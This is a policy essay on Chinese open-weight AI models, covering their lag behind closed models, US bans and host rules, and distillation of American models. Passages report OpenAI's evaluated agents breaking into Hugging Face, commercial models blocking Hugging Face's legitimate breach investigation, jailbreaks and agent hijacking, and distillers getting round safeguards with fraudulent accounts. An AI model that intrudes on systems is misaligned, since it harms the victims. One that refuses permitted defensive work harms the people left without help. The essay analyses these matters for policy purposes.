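The committees overstate their case on the length of the lag. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag by finding the closed model that each open model matched and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in longer attacks on simulated networks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released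 between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models. The research group Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scores about where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's comparison implies a shorter lag of four to five months, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The estimates may differ because they measured different abilities, since a model can be unusually good at building exploits and less good at the rest of an attack. In Z.AI's own figures, Mythos 5 finished nearly twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3 in six hours.

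The committees have a stronger case when they doubt that the lag is *safe*. A six-month lag only postpones the day when anyone can download a given ability. Defenders benefit from the delay if they use it. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. But finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainers fix it and users install the fix, which could easily take longer than six months at a hospital whose scanners run on old software.

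Comparing models by date also leaves out who can use them. For an attacker without unrestricted access to Mythos Preview or Fable 5, GLM-5.3 might be the most capable tool available even though it trails both. The marginal risk of a trailing open model is therefore higher when the safeguards on closed models work better.

Attackers may not need a leading model. A model several generations behind can be good enough against a firm that has not fixed an ordinary weakness, and South Korea's regulators found many firms with deficiencies. The risk to such firms depends on whether open models are capable enough for an attack, and the number of months they trail the frontier is a poor measure of that.

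Good evidence on actual harm is scarce. On 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that no one had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights were released. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The next day, CrowdStrike named the model in its report on the South Korean attacks. This weakens Lambert's point but doesn't refute it, since the attacker also used other models and might have succeeded without GLM-5.3. A lack of known attacks is also less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Anthropic, for example, would have had nothing to report if GTG-1002 had run its model on its own machines.

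### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 a set of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, as OpenAI disclosed that month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* connects the breach to agents that OpenAI was evaluating. OpenAI therefore owned and hosted the models behind the attack, and could see everything they did.

Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to investigate the break-in. Safeguards on American commercial models treated the material as dangerous and blocked the requests, so the company used GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, Axios reported. An analyst investigating a break-in has to show a model the attacker's code and commands and ask what they do, and an attacker who wanted to improve the same code might send much the same request. The hospital pharmacist's question about a dangerous drug combination could likewise come from someone who intends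 harm.

Self-hosting also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send evidence from the break-in to another firm. Such evidence can include passwords, private code and customers' data, and a company that has just lost control of this material has good reason not to share it further. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI counts private hosting among the benefits to weigh against "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

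South Korea's banks may soon face a similar choice. Network separation rules keep financial firms' internal systems apart from the internet, and the authorities are considering relaxing these rules so that banks can use AI for defence. A bank needs an outside connection to use a hosted model, but it could run an open-weight model inside the separated network. It would then have to test and secure the model itself.

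Hugging Face's experience does not show that defenders need Chinese models or models as capable as GLM-5.3. An American open-weight model might have worked if it was good enough at the task. Hosts could also do more for defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organisations use their most capable models for security work, and a company that registered before an attack might not have been refused. But a small hospital or software firm is unlikely to think of registering until it has been hacked, and by then it needs an answer within hours. It could use a downloaded model immediately, although attackers have the same access.

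## US proposals after Kimi K3 to ban Chinese models or regulate their hosts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. In Moonshot's own benchmark results, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. K3 cost far less than comparable American models.

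American officials had eleven days between the two dates, but they had no authority to stop Moonshot, which is in China, from publishing. The measures they considered would have limited what Americans could do with the model or what Moonshot could get from the United States.

### Proposals before and after K3

The broadest proposal predated Kimi K3 by about a year and a half. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to forbid importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Congress did not pass the bill, which, read literally, could have made downloading R1 a crime.

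Trump administration officials worked on narrower plans that year, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. It also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning. The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues who feared regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these plans.

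K3 revived the push for restrictions, helped by the departure of some officials who had opposed them. The White House still did not oppose open weights. In the week after K3's release, Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios defended open development, but he and other officials also accused Chinese companies of theft, saying Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for such conduct "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

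Officials could use the accusation of copying to threaten Moonshot without attacking the open-weight models that many American companies use. The cybersecurity case against K3 was weaker. On 23 July the American and British government testing centres, CAISI and AISI, published a joint evaluation that found K3's hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models. GLM-5.3, which came much closer to the frontier in hacking, was not released until August.

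### What the Entity List and sanctions would reach

Entity List licences cover goods, software and technology sent to a listed company. Downloading a company's model sends it nothing, so Axios overstated the legal effect when it reported that listing a Chinese developer would effectively cut off American access to its models. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes the terms of one listing. In November 2026, Commerce listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, requiring a licence for "all items subject to the EAR" and saying it would presume to refuse applications.

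Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025. It has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face was still able to use GLM-5.2. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American chips for its next model and might deter cautious customers from using K3, but it would not remove copies of K3 already on people's computers.

The administration has hesitated even over this step. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding the companies to the list, but that as of June 2026 the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. After K3's release, an official described talks about listing Moonshot as preliminary, according to *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz).

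Treasury sanctions could do more, because the strictest ones forbid Americans to deal with a company or its property at all. Moonshot requires any company that serves K3 and has more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). Strict sanctions on Moonshot would presumably forbid those agreements, so the biggest American hosts would have to drop the model for all their customers, including those abroad.

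A person who has downloaded K3 and owes Moonshot nothing is a harder case. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that relied partly on published programs that no one could change or withdraw. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block those programs as property, because no one could own or control them. No one can recall K3's weights either, but Moonshot claims rights over them through its licence, so a court might not accept the comparison.

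### Removing Chinese models from government systems

The US government's firmest restrictions apply to its own computers. Pentagon bodies were among the first to act against DeepSeek, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

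The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the ban to civilian agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026, a week after K3's release. DHS published the order, which covers only DeepSeek, on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency can request an exception within 60 days if it shows, for instance, that removal would harm a critical function.

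The wording on third-party products makes this order unusually broad. It would almost certainly cover R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained and renamed version of R1. It also seems to cover a copy of R1 that an agency downloaded in 2025 and runs on its own machines.

DHS gave reasons that apply much more to DeepSeek's app than to a copy of the weights that an agency runs itself. It cited servers in China, the personal data that DeepSeek collects from account holders, and security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, none of which affects such a copy. DHS said only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". It could have cited firmer evidence, such as CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than those built on American models. That finding supports keeping DeepSeek's models out of agents with access to sensitive files,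 but it is a weaker reason to ban a researcher's isolated copy unless the agency obtains an exception.

The order also depends on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which an interagency council recommends exclusions, and DHS, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence each decide for their own part of government (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The government must repeat this process for each supplier, so an agency that stops using DeepSeek can immediately switch to Qwen or K3.

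The No Adversarial AI Act would close that gap. Its sponsor is John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he says the bill would ban "all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems". The same interagency council would keep a public list of the banned models, and agencies could apply for exceptions for purposes such as research. Congress had not passed the bill when Moolenaar said this in October.

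### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026, Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report that went beyond government systems. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies choose Chinese models, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool, as examples.

Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers belonging to US-based companies. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Rules that restrict payments to Chinese companies would therefore not have affected either company.

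The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI will be worse because, as the House Homeland Security Committee writes in the foreword, people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

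The committees are right that a renamed model is harder to find than a radio mast, but it may be easier to replace. A company that sends requests to a hosted model can often switch to another by changing its software, although the committees say that replacing derivative models can take months. Unlike a phone network, a model file doesn't depend on its maker for repairs and updates, so a self-hosted copy of Qwen keeps working if Alibaba stops supporting it.

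The committees make 12 recommendations. Five of them appear in Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for where models come from
- create an "AI bill of materials", a record of what an AI product contains
- bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
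- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The bill of materials addresses the renaming problem most directly. If Airbnb sold its customised Qwen to a hotel chain, the buyer could learn that the model was based on Qwen. But the record depends on what the first company in the supply chain reports, and a small firm that downloads a renamed model from a sharing site may not know its origin.

The infrastructure ban could affect the hospital in the earlier example, because the US government counts health care as critical infrastructure. The hospital might have to stop using R1 for drug questions, even on its own servers and with no data leaving the building. That would depend on which functions the law defined as sensitive. A ban on Chinese models in software that controls infusion pumps would be easier to defend than a ban on using them to summarise staff meetings.

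The American initiative would not restrict anyone. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to get a lower price. If he is right, a warning will not change much without an affordable alternative. A bill that Congress advanced in September would both promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

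| Measure and status | Whom it binds, and what it forbids | Copy already downloaded | Renamed derivative | User abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley bill (not passed) | Anyone who imports Chinese AI into the US | Probably not, since the offence is importing | Unclear | No |
| Entity List (Z.AI listed, Moonshot discussed) | Anyone who sends the company American goods, software or technology without a licence | No | No | Only if they supply the company |
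| Sanctions (threatened) | Americans who deal with the company or its property | Unclear | Unclear | Customers of American hosts |
| DHS order on DeepSeek (in force) | Civilian agencies that buy or keep its products | Yes, on agency systems | Yes, on agency systems | No |
| No Adversarial AI Act (not passed) | Federal agencies that buy or use AI from adversary countries | Yes, on agency systems | Depends on the list | No |
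| House committees' ban (recommended) | Federal contractors and infrastructure operators that use Chinese models for the listed work | Yes, for that work | Yes, if anyone can trace it | No |
| Security warning (dropped in 2025) | No one | No | No | No |
| Host liability (dropped in 2025) | American hosts of Chinese models that cannot guarantee security | Only if a host runs it | If the host can recognise it | Customers of American hosts |

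In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a warning that accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models. It addressed how the companies had built their models, whereas the warning that officials abandoned in 2025 would have discouraged Americans from using them.

### Free speech and "informational materials"

A government can choose its own software without raising many constitutional questions, but a law that stopped the public from publishing or downloading weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the right to speak and to receive others' speech.

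Moonshot could not easily bring that challenge, because a foreign company acting abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who use its models do have them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American researcher who wanted K3, or a company such as Hugging Face that shared it, could make a similar argument.

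Anyone challenging a ban on First Amendment grounds would first have to show that weights are speech, which no court has settled. A federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also exchange weights and learn from studying them. But a court might treat weights more like a machine than a text, because a person can read source code but can't make sense of 2.8 trillion numbers without running them on a computer.

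Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes restrict them. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted the law, mainly because China might obtain the data the app collected on 170 million Americans.

That reasoning would help a government that wanted to ban DeepSeek's app, since the app also sends users' data to China. It would do little to justify a ban on DeepSeek's weights, which send no data anywhere when an American company runs them. To defend that ban, the government would need evidence of another danger, such as help with cyberattacks. Its case would be weakest if it objected to pro-Beijing answers, because courts are most suspicious of laws that target a point of view.

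Congress has also barred the president from using the emergency powers law behind most US sanctions to regulate the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok. The Commerce Department's supply chain powers rest on the same law, so the exemption could also have obstructed the rules the department drafted in 2025.

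The Treasury reads the exemption as covering only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. Under that reading, the exemption protects K3's weights, which are a finished file, better than K3's answers, which Moonshot's servers produce on request. Emergency powers might therefore be enough to stop Americans from paying for Moonshot's API but not from downloading the model. Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

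Commerce has used its supply chain powers against software before. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus program in the United States, but did not penalise people who kept using it. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban would gradually end the use of installed copies too. A model doesn't need updates, so someone who downloaded K3 in July 2026 could still run it years later. This is one reason a ban would be "nearly impossible to enforce", in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

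### Who can run Kimi K3

Anyone may download K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. The file's size depends on its precision, which is the number of bits used to store each parameter. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes. Halving the precision halves the file size, but the model loses some accuracy if the developer did not train it for the lower precision.

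To answer quickly, a model needs all its weights in the fast memory attached to AI chips. Companies usually buy these chips in servers of eight. A server with Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, has 0.64 terabytes of this memory, one with B200 chips has 1.44, and one with the newer B300 chips has a little over 2.

| Bits per parameter | Size of K3's weights | H100 servers needed | B200 servers needed | B300 servers needed |
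|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 3 | 1, almost full | 1 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 5 | 2, almost full | 2 |
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 9 | 4, almost full | 3 |

These are minimums for the weights alone. Each conversation also takes memory, so a server almost filled by the weights could serve very few people at once.

The 4-bit row is probably the closest to how people run K3. Moonshot published Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, mostly at 4 bits. Its weights took up about 0.6 terabytes. They would have taken up 0.5 if every parameter were stored at 4 bits, but parts of the model stayed at higher precision. If Moonshot prepared K3 the same way, its weights would need about 1.7 terabytes, which is too much for one B200 server but would fit on one B300 server.

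A server of that kind costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a large hospital group, a university or a government could afford but a small clinic could not. However, anyone with a credit card may be able to rent one. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $960 a day, which a criminal gang could afford for a short campaign. Someone willing to wait far longer for each answer could keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper.

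K3's size therefore makes it somewhat easier to regulate. Most users will run it through a host or on rented machines, and in both cases a law can reach the company providing the service. For now, a rule for hosts would cover most uses of the very largest open-weight models.

Regulating hosts would not cover smaller models that people run on their own hardware, because no host sees their prompts and no cloud company rents them computing power. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and gpt-oss-20b to run in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. A model with 30 billion parameters takes 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

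How much this weakens a rule for hosts depends on the threat. A small model can already write convincing scam messages in Korean or make fake sexual images of a classmate, so a rule for hosts will not do much about either. Breaking into a well-defended network still seems to take a stronger model, so the rule could help there. That benefit will shrink as developers fit more ability into smaller models, partly by training them on larger models' answers. DeepSeek published six such models alongside R1, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up less than a gigabyte, which is small enough for a phone.

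### Who hosts Chinese models, and on whose chips

Much of the world outside China uses Chinese models on American equipment. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to Bresnick and his co-authors. The American hosts Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models. Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, while China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies.

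On this view, the arrangement undermines American policy because American data centres help Chinese models spread and earn revenue for their developers. The arrangement also gives regulators an opportunity. The United States cannot give orders to Moonshot, but it can impose requirements on American hosts and, to some extent, on foreign data centres that want American chips.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department used its influence over chips to require overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. It does not require a host in Texas to identify a hacker in Madrid who sends prompts to K3, because the host is in the US and the hacker is not a Chinese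 company.

Some hosts of Chinese models are not American and do not depend on new American chips. A rule adopted only by the US would not affect their customers or anyone who uses Moonshot's or DeepSeek's own service.

### What a law could require of hosts

The executive order that the White House considered in 2025 would have made American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models. No host could honestly give that guarantee for any model, Chinese or American. Attackers still get past the safeguards on leading closed models, and CAISI found that hijacking sometimes worked on agents built on American models too. A host that had to pay for every breach would probably drop Chinese models, so the order would in effect have banned them.

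A law could instead make hosts liable for failing to take particular steps, such as filtering malicious requests that a model does not refuse. CAISI's testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with nearly all their malicious requests. The same duties could apply to hosts of every open-weight model above a certain level of ability, because an American model with its refusals removed is just as useful to a hacker.

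**Identity checks.** Hosts could verify customers' identities before giving them access to the most capable models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without completing the rule. Identity checks would deter casual misuse and help police investigate afterwards, but determined groups get around them. The House committees report that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to reach American models that were closed to them.

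Many hosts also have no direct contact with the person who types the prompt. Airbnb's supplier deals with Airbnb rather than its guests, and OpenRouter passes on requests from thousands of developers, who may have customers of their own. Lawmakers would have to decide whether each company in the chain must verify the identity of the next. A small developer with a free app might find it easier to shut it down than to ask users for passports.

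Companies that only rent out machines could check customers' identities too, but they would need a rule for when to check. A law could set a threshold, such as eight data-centre chips, about what K3 needs. That would cover many ordinary companies and miss anyone who runs gpt-oss-120b on one chip.

A host that keeps prompts and answers can search them after an attack. Storage is cheap. If each of the 80,000 daily exchanges in Airbnb's assistant took up 10 kilobytes, a month of them would take up 24 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Privacy is the larger concern, because thieves, courts and governments can all obtain stored logs. If hosts had to keep logs, a hospital that chose a host because it kept none would lose that benefit.

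A host could monitor for abuse by running classifiers on requests as they arrive and having people review those that look dangerous. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every thousand of Airbnb's exchanges, reviewers would have 80 harmless conversations to read each day. At five minutes each, that is nearly seven hours of work for a single customer. Letting software decide would cost less, but a hospital pharmacist who asks about a lethal combination of drugs might then get no answer.

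AWS already does some of this monitoring for OpenAI's closed models, so it would not need new technology to cover the OpenAI open-weight models it exempts. Smaller hosts would have to build or buy a monitoring system. Because they all sell access to the same free weights, they compete largely on price. A host that chooses to pay for monitoring can therefore lose customers to one that does not. A legal duty to monitor would remove that disadvantage among American hosts.

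Regulating American hosts would not remove the advantage of hosts elsewhere. If the duties made K3 much more expensive or intrusive to use on American servers, some customers would buy access directly from Moonshot. Their prompts would then go to a Chinese company, which is the data risk they had avoided by using an American host.

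## Controls on chips and on copying hosted models

A company can keep a model's weights secret and still sell the model's answers to anyone with an account. Another developer can then collect those answers in bulk, train its own model on them and publish that model's weights. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The US government can try to stop this copying at the API that supplies the answers, or it can limit the chips that Chinese developers need to train any model.

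### How distillation works

A developer sends a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, to a stronger model, the teacher, and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers from the prompts. In the original method, from 2015, the student also learned the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, but hosts don't reveal enough of these probabilities for that. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation, as people now use the word, is better described as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. A developer can also have the teacher write new exercises or grade the student's attempts.

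Distillation is cheap because the student model's developer skips much of the trial and error behind the teacher's abilities. AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives Claude Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens, so 4 billion tokens from it would cost about $200,000.

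The student is usually less capable than the model it learns from, especially if it is small. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A student distilled from R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own results. Lambert points out that the student has to generate those attempts itself, and generating them takes most of the computing.

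Chinese developers are short of chips and good training data, which makes distillation attractive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers are more desperate for data than those inside large technology groups, which can draw on data from their sister companies' users. Lambert hears that a Chinese training-data industry is emerging, but it is far behind the one that serves American developers. By selling their models' answers, American hosts also supply training data to their competitors, mostly against their will.

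### What the agencies alleged

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew.

Some requests went straight to the American developers' APIs. Others went through cloud companies, services that offer many models, or unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations", which help customers get around geographic restrictions. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and usage, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and share what they learn with other hosts.

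The agencies published little evidence that outsiders can check, and some of the details are odd. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek first released R1 and V3 months before either came out, so the two could at most have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to build on. These details don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about the rest of the lists.

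Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
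| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are based on the assumption that the campaigns ran for all three months. Alibaba ranks first, which fits poorly with Interconnected's argument, since Alibaba is one of the large groups that should need distillation least.

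Some of these exchanges began with real customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If the hospital pharmacist in the earlier example had used Moonshot's own service, the patient's notes could have gone to a Chinese company and then, without the hospital's knowledge, to an American one. If the hospital had run Kimi on its own servers, the notes would not have gone to either company.

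### The replies, and how much copying explains

The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July the ministry had denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also calling the practice widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that China's foreign ministry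 also rejected the September advisory but did not address the allegations against each company.

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, had given a more specific answer in July, when the White House accused the company of copying Fable to build Kimi K3. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, he wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 about 15 days later, so Moonshot must have set a world record. He is right that nobody can build a model of K3's size from scratch in two weeks. But Fable had also been available for three days in June, before its return on 1 July, and Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stage of K3's training.

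Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected to the lack of evidence. The September advisory repeated the claim about Fable but did not settle the matter. Anthropic says Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.AI.

The agencies call distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because the number of requests shows how much effort a company made, not how much its models improved. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert argues that the model is so good that copying can explain only a small part of its quality. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, grants that a frontier model's answers give a model trained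 on them an excellent start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

Lambert's argument is now weaker for DeepSeek. In February he expected its copying to have a negligible effect, because Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic counted about 80 times as many in two weeks of July, though an unknown share of those were relayed customer requests. Epoch AI's position, between Lambert's and the agencies', seems the most plausible. It estimates, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computing, but not ten times less. To measure the effect properly, someone would have to train the same model with and without answers from American models. The accused companies could do that, but they have little reason to publish the result.

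The abilities a student model picks up also matter for open weights. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The student does not gain the teacher's safeguards with them. Before Z.AI released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model whose hacking ability worried American testers, Z.AI's staff tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. Fable's safeguards hindered them, so they turned to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers. If this account is right, two hosted models helped to produce one of the most dangerous open-weight models. Fable's safeguards against misuse also protected it from copying, but Z.AI only needed one host with weaker safeguards.

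### Ordinary distillation, broken terms and fraud

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and they also learn from other companies' models. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write some of the early training data for its model Inkling. Meta said it had used distillation for Muse Glimmer, whose weights it published in August. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, complains that an American developer may lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model but not from GPT or Claude, whose owners forbid it.

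A customer who ignores such a ban breaks a contract. Lambert recalls that American academics and makers of open models worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, and that no one took action against the smaller ones. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards, or using another firm's stolen API keys, is fraud whatever the customer does with the answers. Secretly forwarding users' prompts may break privacy law. These acts would be just as wrong if the developer kept the resulting model closed, so banning open weights would be a poor remedy.

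The law on copying hosted models is unclear. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports a Chinese intellectual property specialist's view that neither American nor Chinese law has a usable definition of distillation, and that this was why American companies had lobbied instead of suing. The companies might also be uncomfortable arguing in court that training on someone else's text is theft. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them over such training.

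In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful copying. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying, according to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed on this point, although he wants a crackdown on the large campaigns. A government could start by prosecuting the use of fake accounts and stolen keys, which it can do without first defining distillation.

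### What hosts have done, and who pays for it

A single request from a distiller looks much like one from any other customer, so hosts look for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that the API's owner is in the best position to do this, because it sees sign-ups, payments and prompts long before a regulator could. That is true when the developer hosts its own model. When customers reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't see the prompts, so Amazon would have to spot the pattern. Hosts therefore have good reason to share warnings, but sharing more than account details would spread customers' data further.

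**Identity checks.** Anthropic can require identity verification from accounts that show signs of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country such as China, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited. Honest applicants now have to prove more about themselves, but a distiller with stolen identities may still get through.

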